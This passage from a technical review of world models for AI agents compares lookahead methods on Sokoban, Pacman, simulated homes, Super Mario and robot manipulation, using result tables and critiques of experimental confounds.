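| 8-by-8, 4 pellets | 0% | 22% | 54% | 19% | 1% |
| 8-by-8, 6 pellets | 2% | 16% | 41% | 6% | 0% |
| 8-by-8, 8 pellets | 0% | 16% | 37% | 8% | 1% |
| 10-by-10, 8 pellets | 0% | 5% | 12% | 0% | 0% |

In every setting, forward thinking at least doubled the linear version's success rate and beat GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol beat the linear version when there were only two pellets.

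In one published example, the linear version heads for the nearer pellet because the ghost is still far away. When it turns back for the rest of the food, it can't escape the ghost. The forward-thinking version imagines both routes and finds that only the longer one works.

Comparing plans may not explain the whole gain. A linear training example shows only the expert's successful moves, so that version of Agima rarely saw a stuck box or a ghost catching the player. Forward-thinking examples add a second plan, so they contain about twice as many frames and show some of these failures. Training on the extra frames could improve the world model, or the choice of the first plan, even if Agima never compared plans. Testing the forward-thinking version while letting it generate only one plan would separate the two effects.

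### Rewarding success and nothing else

The expert examples determine when Agima imagines an alternative, whether or not the position calls for one. To let Agima learn when to imagine, the researchers trained it further with reinforcement learning on ordinary three-box Sokoban. Agima chooses how much to imagine, then commits to a sequence of actions. It receives a reward of 1 if those actions solve the real puzzle and 0 if they don't.

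The learning method, GRPO, makes eight attempts at each puzzle and compares every reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_8)}$$

If two of the eight attempts succeed, each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes the text of the successful attempts more likely and the text of the failed ones less likely. That text includes decisions such as whether to imagine a second plan. GRPO doesn't identify which decision determined an attempt's outcome, but over many puzzles, useful decisions should appear more often in successful attempts.

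The reward applies only to the text, and this stage does not train the drawings to match real frames. Because the reward comes from the real puzzle, Agima gets no reward for a bad plan that a drawing makes look good. This partly protects against model exploitation during training, but inaccurate drawings can still mislead Agima when it plays.

After 200 training steps, the versions with branching and forward thinking had both improved on the three- and four-box trap puzzles. These averages cover 400 puzzles:

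| Version | Success | Imagined actions per puzzle | Executed actions per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward thinking, before | 30.3% | 27.8 | 17.9 |
| Forward thinking, after | 41.0% | 22.2 | 17.5 |
| Branching, before | 30.0% | 23.6 | 18.6 |
| Branching, after | 50.3% | 21.6 | 18.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro averages about 26% on the same four sets. The starting versions began near the linear version's average of 30.5% because they had trained on a mixture of linear examples and one other pattern.

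Reinforcement learning also substantially improved the linear version, so better decisions about when to imagine an alternative explain only part of these gains. Branching ended up ahead of the linear version on the Fork puzzles, which is the clearest sign that the alternatives themselves were useful.

The action-only agent went through the same training. Its success on the training puzzles rose from near zero to about 15%, but it still solved almost none of the trap puzzles. The researchers interpret this as a limit on what an agent without imagination can learn from reward. The comparison is somewhat unequal, though, because under GRPO an agent learns nothing from a puzzle if all eight of its attempts fail. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time gets both successes and failures on only about 8% of puzzles, compared with about 94% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. The action-only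 agent therefore had far less to learn from, at least at first, and a longer run or easier puzzles might have narrowed the gap.

### Learning when to imagine another plan

Before reinforcement learning, the forward-thinking version usually set out from the start to compare two plans. Afterward it imagined one plan, judged the result, and went on to another only if it expected the first to fail. In some puzzles it rejected two plans and found a third that worked, although its training examples had never contained more than two. The table shows how these decisions changed over the 200 steps:

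| Puzzle set | Imagined a second plan | Judged the first plan a failure | First plan really failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock, 3 boxes | 83% → 22% | 32% → 100% | 61% → 95% |
| Deadlock, 4 boxes | 76% → 37% | 55% → 100% | 81% → 97% |
| Fork, 3 boxes | 80% → 30% | 54% → 100% | 73% → 97% |
| Fork, 4 boxes | 77% → 34% | 58% → 100% | 85% → 100% |

The first column of percentages covers all the puzzles in each set. The other two cover only cases with a second plan, and the researchers found the real outcomes by playing the first plan in the game.

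The starting version imagined a second plan in 79% of puzzles, yet it did no better than the linear version, which never compares plans. It often failed to notice that the first plan didn't work, so having a second plan to compare helped little. On three-box Deadlock, 61% of the first plans in these comparisons failed, but Agima judged only 32% to be failures.

After training, Agima was nearly always right when it rejected a plan. The table doesn't show how often it accepted a bad one, but the overall success rate gives a minimum. Agima imagined a second plan in about 31% of puzzles and went ahead with its first plan in the other 69%. It solved only 41% of all puzzles. Even if all its successes were among that 69%, at least 28% of all puzzles ended in failure without a second plan, so at least two in five of the first plans it accepted were bad. Accepting bad plans therefore remained a much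 bigger problem than rejecting good ones.

A published example from an earlier stage of training shows this kind of mistake. Agima reviews a plan for a three-box puzzle and predicts that all the boxes will reach their targets in nine moves, but the plan fails in the real game.

The share of puzzles with at least one branch barely changed, from 81.8% to 83.5%, and the average number of branches rose from 1.70 to 1.89. The increase was clearest on the four-box Fork puzzles, where the share with three or more branches rose from 35% to 54%. Agima also placed more of its branches at critical moments, when at least one available action would make the puzzle unsolvable.

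The success rate rose without any increase in the number of imagined frames. Forward thinking used 20% fewer imagined actions after training, even though Agima's reward, unlike the one in *Imagine-then-Plan*, has no penalty for imagined steps. Most of the reduction probably came from dropping unnecessary second plans. The average fell to 20.9 after 100 training steps, then rose to 22.2. Without a penalty, it might rise further with longer training.

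### Failures and the missing computation control

The published failures include mistakes in both prediction and judgment. In a Pacman game, the ghost catches the player on the seventeenth action, but Agima had imagined play continuing for seven more moves. In a four-box Sokoban puzzle, it stops with two boxes on their targets, and in a maze it stops before reaching the goal. A PushT attempt ends with the object covering 32.4% of its target, below the 80% required for success. The researchers selected these games as illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate how often such failures occur.

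The paper's analysis of imagined and executed actions also does not measure how much computation lookahead takes, either in running time or in arithmetic operations. Drawing a frame takes far more computation than writing a move. After reinforcement learning, the branching version drew about 22 frames to play 18 moves, while the action-only agent drew none. No baseline received the same amount of computation. One fair test would let the action-only agent write many complete plans and choose the most common one. Another would let a text-reasoning agent write descriptions of the board until it had used as much computation as Agima uses for drawing.

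## Prediction quality and task success in simulated homes and Super Mario

A world model can produce convincing images and still lead an agent to a bad action, as GPT-4o did when it drew cracks in a tree trunk that was out of reach. Experiments in simulated homes, on a simulated tabletop and in Super Mario Bros. suggest that a prediction has to change correctly when the proposed action changes, and that the agent needs a score that tracks progress toward the goal. Attractive frames and a low average error don't guarantee either of these.

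### A video generator inside the planning loop

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *World-in-World*, put video generators into the planning loop of an agent that moves through realistic 3D scenes. Most of these generators were trained on web video and had never served as world models for an agent. The agent proposes several plans from its current view, in most tests using a vision-language model with 72 billion parameters. A converter turns each plan into input the generator accepts, which may be a text description, a camera path or a list of actions. The generator then produces a video of what the agent would see, and a scorer $S$ rates the plan and its video against the goal. The agent acts on the plan with the best score. In navigation, it carries out only the first part of that plan before planning again.

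The benchmark has four tasks:

| Task | What the agent has to do | Size of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Active recognition | Identify a marked object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle | 551 episodes |
| Image-goal navigation | Find the spot from which someone took a given picture | 144 episodes |
| Question answering | Explore a home and answer a question, such as how many cushions are on the sofa | 184 questions |
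| Manipulation | Move objects with a robot arm | 200 episodes |

In recognition and question answering, the agent also uses the imagined views as evidence for its answer. If a chair hides most of an object, an imagined view from the other side may help the agent identify it. Only navigation and manipulation measure how well predictions help the agent choose its movements.

### Success with and without a world model

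These are results for the agent with the vision-language policy. "Trained" means that Zhang and colleagues trained the generator further on recordings that pair actions with the resulting views, from homes that don't appear in the test:

| World model | Recognition | Navigation | Question answering (score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 35.4% | 45.7 |
| Hunyuan | 57.7% | 36.1% | 46.8 |
| SVD | 57.7% | 40.3% | 46.9 |
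| SVD, trained | 61.0% | 43.1% | 46.4 |
| Wan2.1 | 58.3% | 38.2% | 45.7 |
| Wan2.1, trained | 62.6% | 45.1% | 48.2 |
| Wan2.2 (large version) | 59.5% | 43.1% | 47.2 |
| Wan2.2 (large version), trained | 62.4% | 46.5% | 48.4 |
| Runway Gen4 | 64.8% | – | – |

The best world models added about 14 percentage points in recognition and 11 in navigation, but only about 3 in question answering. With Runway Gen4, the agent also needed 4.1 steps per recognition episode instead of 6.2.

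The agent without a world model never compares plans, so part of the gain could come from the comparison and not from the predictions. This seems unlikely in navigation, where the agent with Hunyuan went through the same loop and succeeded in only one more of the 144 episodes. In recognition, every generator in the table added at least seven points, including those that hardly helped in navigation, so the procedure may account for some of the improvement there. Replacing the frames with blank or stale ones, as in the tests of Agima, would show how much of the improvement comes from the procedure.

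The gains nearly disappeared in manipulation. The agent succeeded in 44.5% of episodes without a world model and 46.5% with the best one, a difference of four episodes in 200. None of the five generators without extra training raised the success rate, and three lowered it by half a percentage point. Current generators often get contact and friction wrong, which matters when pushing a block but not when turning a camera, since that changes only the viewpoint.

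Predictions helped weaker policies far more than stronger ones. A different manipulation policy improved from 24.0% to 44.7% with the trained SVD, and a simple rule-based navigator improved from 2% to 23% with the trained Wan2.1. The Atari results for JOWA and MuZero are consistent with this.

### Looks, accuracy and training on actions

Zhang and colleagues measured visual quality by averaging two automatic ratings that imitate human judgments, one of beauty and one of image quality. Across the generators, this measure was only weakly related to success in recognition. A second measure, which they call controllability, was more clearly related to it. Controllability measures a form of accuracy by comparing the predicted view with the view the agent actually gets after the same action, using a score for how different two images look to people. Good-looking frames can be inaccurate, so the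 weak relation between visual quality and success doesn't mean that accuracy is unimportant.

A generator that takes text prompts has trouble with accuracy because the prompts are coarse. The agent moves in steps of 0.2 meters and turns of 22.5 degrees, and a model trained on captioned web videos has rarely had to distinguish a 22.5-degree turn from a 45-degree one. Training on action data addresses this. Recognition improved for all six generators tested both with and without the training, and navigation improved for five. Individual gains of a few points could be due to chance, especially with 144 navigation episodes, but chance is a less likely explanation for gains this consistent.

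However, most of the trained models also received a 360-degree panorama instead of the ordinary front view, so the data was not the only change. When SVD was trained with the front view, its recognition barely improved (from 57.7% to 57.9%) and its navigation success fell from 40.3% to 38.2%. Its gains therefore seem to depend on the panorama. Wan2.1 kept its gains with the front view, and its navigation success was even higher, at 48.6%.

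More action data also improved recognition. The recognition rate with Wan2.1 rose from 60.3% after 400 training examples to 63.3% after 80,000, and with SVD it rose from under 57% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adding action data is more effective than switching to a better pretrained generator. After training on action data, SVD, with 1.5 billion parameters, beats a version of Wan2.1 that lacks this training and is about nine times as large. But the study's best recognition result came from Runway Gen4, a commercial generator without this training, so a better generator can evidently help a lot too.

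### More simulations and a simpler score

As the average number of simulated futures rose from three per episode to eleven, success in recognition also increased, from 53.4% to 61.0% with SVD and from 56.6% to 62.6% with Wan2.1. As with RIG and Agima, no agent without a world model got the same increase in computation.

Changing the scorer had about as large an effect as training the generator. In the main navigation tests, a vision-language model judged the imagined videos. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a simple rule that picks the plan whose predicted view looks most like the goal picture. Success rose from 43.1% to 47.9% with SVD and from 45.1% to 48.6% with Wan2.1, and the agent took shorter routes. The generators were the same, so the vision-language model had not been using some of the information in their predictions.

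### Models that ignore the action

Zhang and colleagues observed that generators in unfamiliar scenes sometimes produce a plausible video of something other than the requested action. In *Imagining Before Acting*, a master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, Pan (2026) makes the stronger claim that world models can silently ignore actions while producing excellent predictions.

Such a model is useless for choosing between actions, because every candidate leads to the same imagined future:

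$$M(o_t, a) = M(o_t, a') \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; S\big(M(o_t, a)\big) = S\big(M(o_t, a')\big)$$

If the score depends only on the outcome, all the candidates tie and the choice is arbitrary. If the model generates its futures with some randomness, the agent picks whichever candidate scored highest by chance. More search doesn't help in either case.

A model can ignore actions and still have a low error on recorded play. Consecutive frames are often nearly identical, so copying the last frame is a good prediction. Recorded actions are also easy to guess from the situation. In the Sokoban position worked by hand earlier, an expert always pushes the box right first. A model trained only on expert games could learn to show the box moving right whatever the agent proposes. It would predict expert games perfectly, but if the agent proposed the fatal push up, it would still show the box moving right,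 toward the solution.

The thesis bases its claim on a project Pan worked on with others. In *Nano World Models*, Huang, Kaushik and colleagues (2026) trained three world models for PushT, the block-pushing task. The models differed mainly in their latent space. One used SD-VAE, an encoder designed to compress images for a decoder to restore. The other two used Web-DINO and V-JEPA 2.1, encoders that learned to capture what an image or video contains.

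For 32 recorded episodes, the researchers gave each model the actions that had really led to the goal, then no movement, then random actions. They measured how far the last predicted latent state was from the goal's. Distances are comparable only within a row:

| Latent space | Starting frame | True actions | No movement | Random actions | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-VAE | 0.078 | 0.014 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 25% |
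| Web-DINO | 0.312 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0.834 | 0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.206 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0% |

With SD-VAE, only the true actions brought the prediction much closer to the goal. With the other two models, the choice of action made almost no difference, and planning never succeeded, even with a larger search.

These numbers support only part of the thesis's claim. The experiment shows that a model can learn to ignore its action input without any warning during training, but the claim that such models predict excellently would need other evidence. By this measure, the two models that ignored actions predicted poorly. Their predictions ended up almost three times as far from the goal as the starting frame was, so an agent would have done better by assuming that nothing changes.

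Such encoders can still support planning. DINO-WM, an earlier world model that also predicts the features of a pretrained image encoder, reached 84% of nearby goals in a PushT test reported below. The problem probably comes from combining these encoders with this training method. Huang and colleagues say their training objective didn't sufficiently force the models to use the action. Comparing predictions under true and shuffled actions is an easy way to catch the problem before building a planner.

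### When small details decide the game

Results on Atari games, by contrast, suggest that visual quality matters. DIAMOND, which Alonso, Jelley and colleagues presented in *Diffusion for World Modeling* (2024), generates game frames by diffusion and trains a policy inside them. Agents trained this way performed better when the frames had finer visual detail.

The two findings are compatible if the visual details affect the game. In Breakout the ball covers only a few pixels. A frame could get the same beauty rating with or without the ball, but a policy can't learn to hit a ball that keeps vanishing. The quality ratings used in the simulated homes give no special weight to such objects. DIAMOND also uses its world model for training in imagination, where a policy can learn a bad habit from a recurring visual error. Its result is therefore weaker evidence about lookahead, where the agent needs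 only enough detail to rank a few plans correctly.

### LeMario: good predictions and a pipe in the way

An agent whose world model responds to actions and predicts well can still fail because it scores the predictions badly. One example is *LeMario*, a hobby-scale project from July 2026. Bai (2026) rebuilt a small world model called LeWorldModel from scratch and trained it on Super Mario Bros.

LeWorldModel is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which means that it predicts the latent state of the next frame and never draws the frame. In LeMario, an encoder reduces each frame to 192 numbers, and a transformer predicts the next 192 from earlier frames and the buttons pressed. One step covers five frames of the game. The training loss has two parts:

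$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + 0.1\, R(z)$$

The first part is the prediction error. With this part alone, an encoder could make predictions perfect but useless by giving every frame the same 192 numbers. The second part, $R$, prevents this by penalizing latent states that aren't varied enough.

LeMario learned from 737,134 frames across 32 Super Mario levels. Bai then tested it on episodes left out of training, comparing it with a baseline that predicts no change and with the same model given shuffled actions. Its predictions depended on the actions, and it outperformed strong baselines when predicting five steps ahead, a little under half a second of play.

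The planner receives no reward and no instructions, only a picture of the goal. It encodes that picture as $z_g$ and searches for the button presses whose predicted outcome comes closest:

$$\min_{a_1, \ldots, a_H} \lVert \hat{z}_H(a_1, \ldots, a_H) - z_g \rVert^2$$

Mario finished within two and five pixels of nearby targets, but when the goals were farther into the level, he could not reliably jump over the first major obstacle or find the way to a single distant goal image.

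This is probably because distance between latent states is a poor measure of progress. The latent state holds whatever helps to predict the next frame, including the timer, the enemies and the current animation, so Mario can be in the right place and still count as far from the goal because the timer differs. Obstacles can also make the measure misleading. When Mario stands against a pipe with the goal just beyond it, backing up for a better jump may make the screen look less like the goal, so the planner may reject that move.

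Mario's horizontal position could easily be recovered from the latent state, but the distance measure gave it no special weight. Intermediate goal pictures along the route helped Mario get farther, though they also supplied part of the solution.

The same kind of score improved navigation in the simulated homes. Little moves there except the camera, so a view that resembles the goal picture usually comes from a nearby place. In Mario, however, the clock runs and enemies walk regardless of what the player does.

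LeMario is one developer's project with one small model and one game, so it can't show how common this failure is or prove that such models can't play Mario. The failure may also have a different cause from the one diagnosed, such as too few clean jumps in the recordings or a search that rarely tried holding the jump button long enough. The project does show that a model can pass sensible tests of prediction and still be a poor basis for planning.

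Research on related models supports the diagnosis. *Temporal-Distance JEPA* keeps LeWorldModel's design but uses the order of recorded steps to learn how far apart two states are in time, and plans with that measure. It matched or outperformed LeWorldModel in every environment tested. Pan also built a robot planner that scores by estimated steps left rather than visual similarity, and it performed substantially better than imitation alone.

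Performance can also depend on which predicted state the planner scores. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang examined planners that choose $H$ actions but execute only the first $K$ before replanning. If such a planner scores only the state after action $H$, it may favor a plan that wastes the first $K$ actions and catches up later. The agent then executes the wasted actions, replans, and may never reach the useful ones. Scoring the state after action $K$ instead repaired performance in PushT and in a two-room environment. Bad scoring rules may therefore cause some failures that look like world-model errors.

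### ID-WM: choosing the subgoals first

Intermediate goals helped in Mario, but a person had to choose them. *Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents ID-WM, a planner that finds its own. It uses one world model to decide where to go and another to decide how to get there.

The high-level model takes the current state and a vector of random noise $n$, and generates a state that the agent could reach within a fixed number of steps. Different noise gives different reachable states, so the planner can treat the noise as if it were an action. It searches for a chain of five noise vectors that ends near the goal:

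$$\min_{n_1, \ldots, n_5} \lVert \hat{s}_5 - s_g \rVert + \alpha\, R(n_1, \ldots, n_5)$$

Here $\hat{s}_5$ is the last generated state and $s_g$ is the goal. The term $R$ guards against model exploitation by penalizing extreme noise values, which could produce impossible states such as a jump through a wall.

The low-level model predicts the next state from an action. For each subgoal in turn, the planner searches for actions that reach it, carries them out and observes the result. After the last subgoal, it plans a new chain. Each subgoal is at most 25 game steps from the one before, so a chain can cover 125 game steps, but neither model has to make more than five predictions in a row.

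Zhou and colleagues compared ID-WM with a single-level planner and with imitation of recorded behavior. The table shows success rates when the agents receive exact coordinates instead of images:

| Task | Imitation | Single-level planner | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 80% | 97% | 99% |
| Two rooms | 100% | 88% | 100% |
| PushT, fixed goal | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| PushT, random goals | 21% | 21% | 77% |
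| PushT, fixed goal, augmented data | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| PushT, random goals, augmented data | 15% | 10% | 100% |

The augmented data contain shifted and rotated copies of the recordings. ID-WM succeeds 96% of the time on average, compared with 41% for the single-level planner and 69% for imitation, the best baseline overall. The paper's headline gains of 135% and 38.5% are the relative differences between these averages. Nearly all the gain over the single-level planner comes from PushT, and imitation does as well as ID-WM when the goal never changes.

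ID-WM takes about 53 seconds to reach a goal, compared with 17 for the single-level planner. To equalize time, the researchers let the single-level planner replan three times as often, but its success with random goals rose only from 21% to 28%. This rules out running time as an explanation for ID-WM's gain. The researchers conclude that the single-level planner's main problem was compounding error, not a lack of search. However, replanning more often doesn't make any single search more thorough, and finding a good sequence of 25 actions is much harder than finding one of five.

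ID-WM's success also depends on how it divides the route. In one PushT test, it succeeded 96% of the time with five subgoals spaced five model steps apart, but 6% of the time with twenty-five subgoals spaced one step apart. The two routes cover the same distance, but the longer chain of subgoals brings back the large search and the accumulated errors.

Exact coordinates avoid LeMario's difficulty, since they contain no clock or scenery to distort the distance to the goal. The tests with images are therefore a better guide to games. ID-WM used DINO-WM as its low-level model here, so the comparison between the two isolates the effect of the subgoals. HWM is another two-level planner:

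| Distance to goal in PushT | DINO-WM | HWM | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

Subgoals clearly extend how far the agent can plan. With random goals, however, ID-WM succeeded 77% of the time when planning from coordinates but still fails in about three of four attempts when planning from images.

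In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) put a subgoal planner on top of a frozen LeWorldModel and tested it on PushT and a cube task. They found that adding this level of planning did not automatically improve performance, so ID-WM's results may depend on its particular way of generating reachable subgoals.

*LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026), a later model from the same family, takes another approach to distant goals by training a single network both to predict the next latent state and to propose actions. The planner then tests plausible actions proposed by the policy, as in MuZero. Success on long-horizon tasks rose from 10.9% with earlier JEPA models to 46.2%.

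## Robot experiments on whether the future must be generated at all

Learning to predict images can improve an agent even if it never looks ahead, and most of the game studies can't separate this benefit from the benefit of lookahead. Since March 2026, robotics researchers have compared closely matched networks that all learn to predict video but differ in whether the part that chooses actions has access to a predicted future.

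The experiments use robot manipulation tasks, such as putting a bowl on a stove, and most are run in simulation. Access to a predicted future made a large difference in unfamiliar conditions but almost none in familiar ones. The network rarely had to finish generating the predicted image to get the benefit.

### Where the action part reads the future

A world-action model for robots usually joins two transformers. In Fast-WAM and its variants, the video part has 5 billion parameters and is initialized from a pretrained video generator, and the action part has about 1 billion. The video part receives the compressed current camera frame, followed by slots for future frames. These slots start as random noise, which the network removes in ten steps, as Dreamer 4 does in four. The action part also starts from noise and turns it into a chunk of 32 actions in ten steps.

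The action part uses the video part's internal activations rather than finished images. These activations are the numbers that the video layers compute while processing the current frame and the future slots. Some models denoise the video and actions together, so the future that the action part receives starts as pure noise and becomes sharper at each step. Others finish the video first and then generate the actions. In both cases, generating the video takes most of the time because it involves far more data and a larger network than generating the actions.

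### Fast-WAM: train on the future, then skip it

*Fast-WAM* tests whether the robot needs the slots for future frames when it acts. During training, its video part learns to predict future frames, but its action part can read only the activations for the current frame. When the robot acts, Fast-WAM removes the future slots and runs the video part once.

The researchers compared it with two versions that generate a future and one that never trained on video prediction. LIBERO has 40 tasks for one robot arm, and RoboTwin has more than 50 for two arms:

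| Version | LIBERO | RoboTwin |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | 91.8% |
| Video and actions generated together | 98.5% | 90.6% |
| Video generated first | 98.0% | 91.3% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 93.5% | 83.8% |

Skipping video generation before acting lowered scores by less than one point on LIBERO and not at all on RoboTwin, while removing video prediction from training lowered them by four and eight points, respectively. When a real robot folded towels, the version trained without video prediction succeeded only 10% of the time, and the other three did much better. Fast-WAM, which skips video generation, took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 810 for the version that generates the video first. The researchers concluded that video prediction may help mainly through what the network learns from it during training.

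The tie on RoboTwin is an average over tasks with large differences in both directions. In ordinary scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62 of 100 trials, while the version that generates video and actions together did so in 3. That version was better at placing a stapler on a pad, with 85 successes to Fast-WAM's 77. Generating the future may therefore help with some tasks and hurt with others.

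LIBERO also leaves little room for improvement, since every version with video training succeeds at least 97% of the time. Its test scenes closely resemble the training scenes, so a network can do well by reproducing behavior from training.

### The same comparison under changed conditions

Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, repeated the comparison in September with harder tests. Their two networks had the same pretrained video generator, training data and training budget. The only difference was whether the action part could read the future slots:

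| Test | Future generated | Current frame only |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar LIBERO tasks | 97.75% | 96.85% |
| Changed conditions (LIBERO-Plus) | 67.7% | 53.8% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 96.95% | 88.5% |
| Held-out tasks, no data | 6.25% | 2.1% |
| Held-out tasks, video without actions | 69.9% | 5.9% |

LIBERO-Plus changes features such as the camera angle, lighting, background and wording of the instruction, and the networks received no further training for it. For the held-out tests, the researchers left out one of LIBERO's four task groups at a time. In the last row, the video part could learn from recordings of the missing tasks, but these recordings had no data on the robot's movements from which the action part could learn.

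A plausible explanation for the 64-point gap in the last row is that the video part learns from the recordings what a successful attempt looks like, and the action part uses the future slots to turn this into movements. It can do so because it has already learned from other tasks which movements produce a given change in the scene. Without those slots, the action part benefits only if the recordings happen to improve the activations for the current frame. The result is strong evidence that a predicted future can carry knowledge from video to actions, but weaker evidence about ordinary play on tasks the agent has practiced.

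The future also helped much more on some held-out tasks than on others. The network that used it succeeded about 95% of the time on tasks about spatial relations and objects, but only 32% of the time on the longest ones.

*Faster-WAM* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had found a similar gap on LIBERO-Plus in August, with a success rate of 66.3% for a network that generates the future and 49.1% for one that doesn't. It also introduces a design that runs the video part once with noise in the future slots. This design succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 51.0% for a control with the same design but no future slots. The gain was largest when the camera moved, with success rising from 16% to 54%. *WAMotor* (2026), a later paper on making these models faster, cites this work as evidence that skipping the future can make a robot less robust.

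The two studies aren't fully independent, since both build on Fast-WAM's design and the same video generator. A policy can also cope with changed conditions without predicting the future. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a forward policy called π0.5 predicted no video but scored 84.4% on LIBERO-Plus, higher than any of their own networks. Unlike their networks, it had already trained on a large collection of robot data.

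### One pass over pure noise

Zhou and colleagues then tested how much of the future the action part needs. Without changing the weights, they stopped the video part of a trained network before it finished the ten passes it normally uses to generate the future. The action part kept reading the activations from the last pass that ran.

With a single pass, the network formed its activations while the future slots still held only noise. Even so, on LIBERO's spatial tasks, it beat the current-frame version by 26 points under changed conditions and by 90 points on held-out tasks with video. The nine remaining passes added at most 1.8 points in any test and slightly lowered success under changed conditions.

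The video part receives the noise, which contains no information about the scene, along with the current frame and the instruction. It is trained to turn the noise into the future that should follow. Even the first step requires the network to compute something about how the scene is likely to change, and the action part can use that computation before any recognizable picture exists.

Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, derive what the best possible first prediction would be. Let $z$ be the true future, $n$ the noise and $c$ the current frame and instruction. The network learns to predict the direction $z-n$ with the smallest squared error. At the start it knows $n$ exactly but knows nothing about $z$ beyond what $c$ implies, so its best answer is $\mathbb{E}[z \mid c]-n$. Adding this to the noise gives

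$$n + \big(\mathbb{E}[z \mid c]-n\big) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]$$

which is the average of all the futures that might follow. If a robot might reach around a cup on either side, the average blurs both movements together. When there is really only one sensible way to do the task, the average is already a good guide.

Zhou and colleagues trained versions that filled the future slots with zeros or learned values instead of noise. Success on the held-out spatial tasks fell from 97% to about 10%, and success under changed conditions fell by more than 20 points, so the extra slots and computation don't explain the benefit. The video generator had learned to turn noise into video before it learned to control a robot, and noise in the future slots apparently makes that knowledge available.

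### Simple-WAM

Simple-WAM, the network that Zhou and colleagues built from these findings, always runs its video part once, on pure noise. Ordinary training rarely includes pure noise, so they use it in half of the training examples and partly clean futures in the other half.

Simple-WAM scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus, 12 points more than the network that generates the whole future. On held-out LIBERO tasks with video it scored 73.6%, compared with 69.9%. The researchers also tested it on RoboTwin and on a real two-armed robot:

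| Test | Future generated | Current frame only | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, ten demonstrations per task | 35.0% | 4.8% | 37.2% |
| RoboTwin, held-out tasks with video | 47.3% | 4.8% | 44.5% |
| Real robot, familiar conditions | 87.0 | 87.6 | 85.3 |
| Real robot, changed conditions | 68.3 | 25.2 | 69.2 |
| Real robot, held-out task with video | 68.9 | 10.0 | 87.8 |
| Time per action chunk | 286.9 ms | 62.0 ms | 74.7 ms |

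The real-robot scores are the average percentage of subgoals completed, with 30 runs per task. As in the simulations, the scores are tied in familiar conditions and far apart in unfamiliar ones. Simple-WAM takes only about a fifth longer than the current-frame network, so here it gets most of the benefit of a predicted future for little extra time.

Simple-WAM's lead on LIBERO-Plus doesn't show that finishing the picture of the future is harmful, because its training also included far more examples of pure noise. Without those extra examples, its average across three kinds of test on the spatial tasks fell from 94.2% to 90.8%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Simple-WAM also leads because an unusual camera view can corrupt a generated future, while noise has no picture to corrupt.

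A second group, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), found a much smaller benefit from noise-filled slots alone in *Foresight Without Seeing*, which started from an older video generator. Adding the slots raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 53.6% to 58.5%. Success reached 76.7% when the network also learned to summarize the change between the current and future frames of each demonstration. Without the slots, that extra training signal hardly helped, with success at 54.8%. The slots may therefore give the action part access to a prediction without ensuring that the prediction emphasizes what matters for control.

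### When noise is not enough

LIBERO demonstrations are fairly uniform, so the average future is often close to the one that the demonstrator produced. Kapoor and colleagues tested a more varied dataset called DROID, which contains recordings of robot arms from hundreds of different scenes. They trained networks on it and tested them in simulated environments that the networks had never seen:

| Method | Success on unseen DROID tasks |
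|---|---|
| Future generated first | 96.7% |
| iWAM | 93.3% |
| Fast-WAM | 9.2% |
| One pass over random noise | under 3% |

On a modified version of LIBERO, one pass over random noise matched the network that generates its future, with about 55% and 54% success respectively, but it failed almost completely on DROID. Kapoor and colleagues attribute the failure to training. Each demonstration pairs one real future with the actions that produced it, but random noise may correspond to a different future that needs different actions. In one recording, the gripper closes at the hinge of a pair of tongs, while a future generated from random noise shows it closing early around the arms. If the action part receives the generated future while learning the recorded actions, it learns to match that future with the wrong actions.

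The missing image detail can't be the only problem, because the action part still learned the demonstrated actions poorly when the researchers finished the randomly generated futures before training it on them.

iWAM corrects the mismatch without generating a finished future when the robot acts:

1. During training, it runs the video model backward from the demonstrated future to find the noise that would have produced it.
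2. It makes one pass forward from that noise. The action part reads the internal activations and learns the demonstrated actions.
3. When the robot acts, iWAM draws new random noise, makes one forward pass and reads the activations in the same way.

A standard video model needs many passes to turn noise into video or video into noise, so iWAM first learns to do both in large steps. Its method resembles Dreamer 4's shortcut training, except that it works in both directions. A single pass can then indicate one particular future instead of an average. A version with a faster action part responded about six times as fast as the network that generates the future, and succeeded in 91.7% of the simulated trials. On a real robot, that version succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 80% for the network that generates the future and 13% for Fast-WAM.

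The gap to Fast-WAM is large, but access to the future may not explain all of it. Both iWAM and the generating network use prompt guidance, a technique that makes a video follow its written instruction more closely. Fast-WAM has no equivalent setting when it acts, and it often handled the wrong object. Giving all the networks the same guidance, or none, would show how much guidance contributes to the gap. The simulated results cover only three tasks, with 40 trials each.

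Kapoor and colleagues did not test Simple-WAM on DROID. Simple-WAM's training includes partly clean futures that match the demonstrated actions, so it may do better than their version with random noise. Still, the evidence that noise is sufficient comes mainly from datasets where the possible futures are similar.

### GlanceWAM: an occasional look ahead

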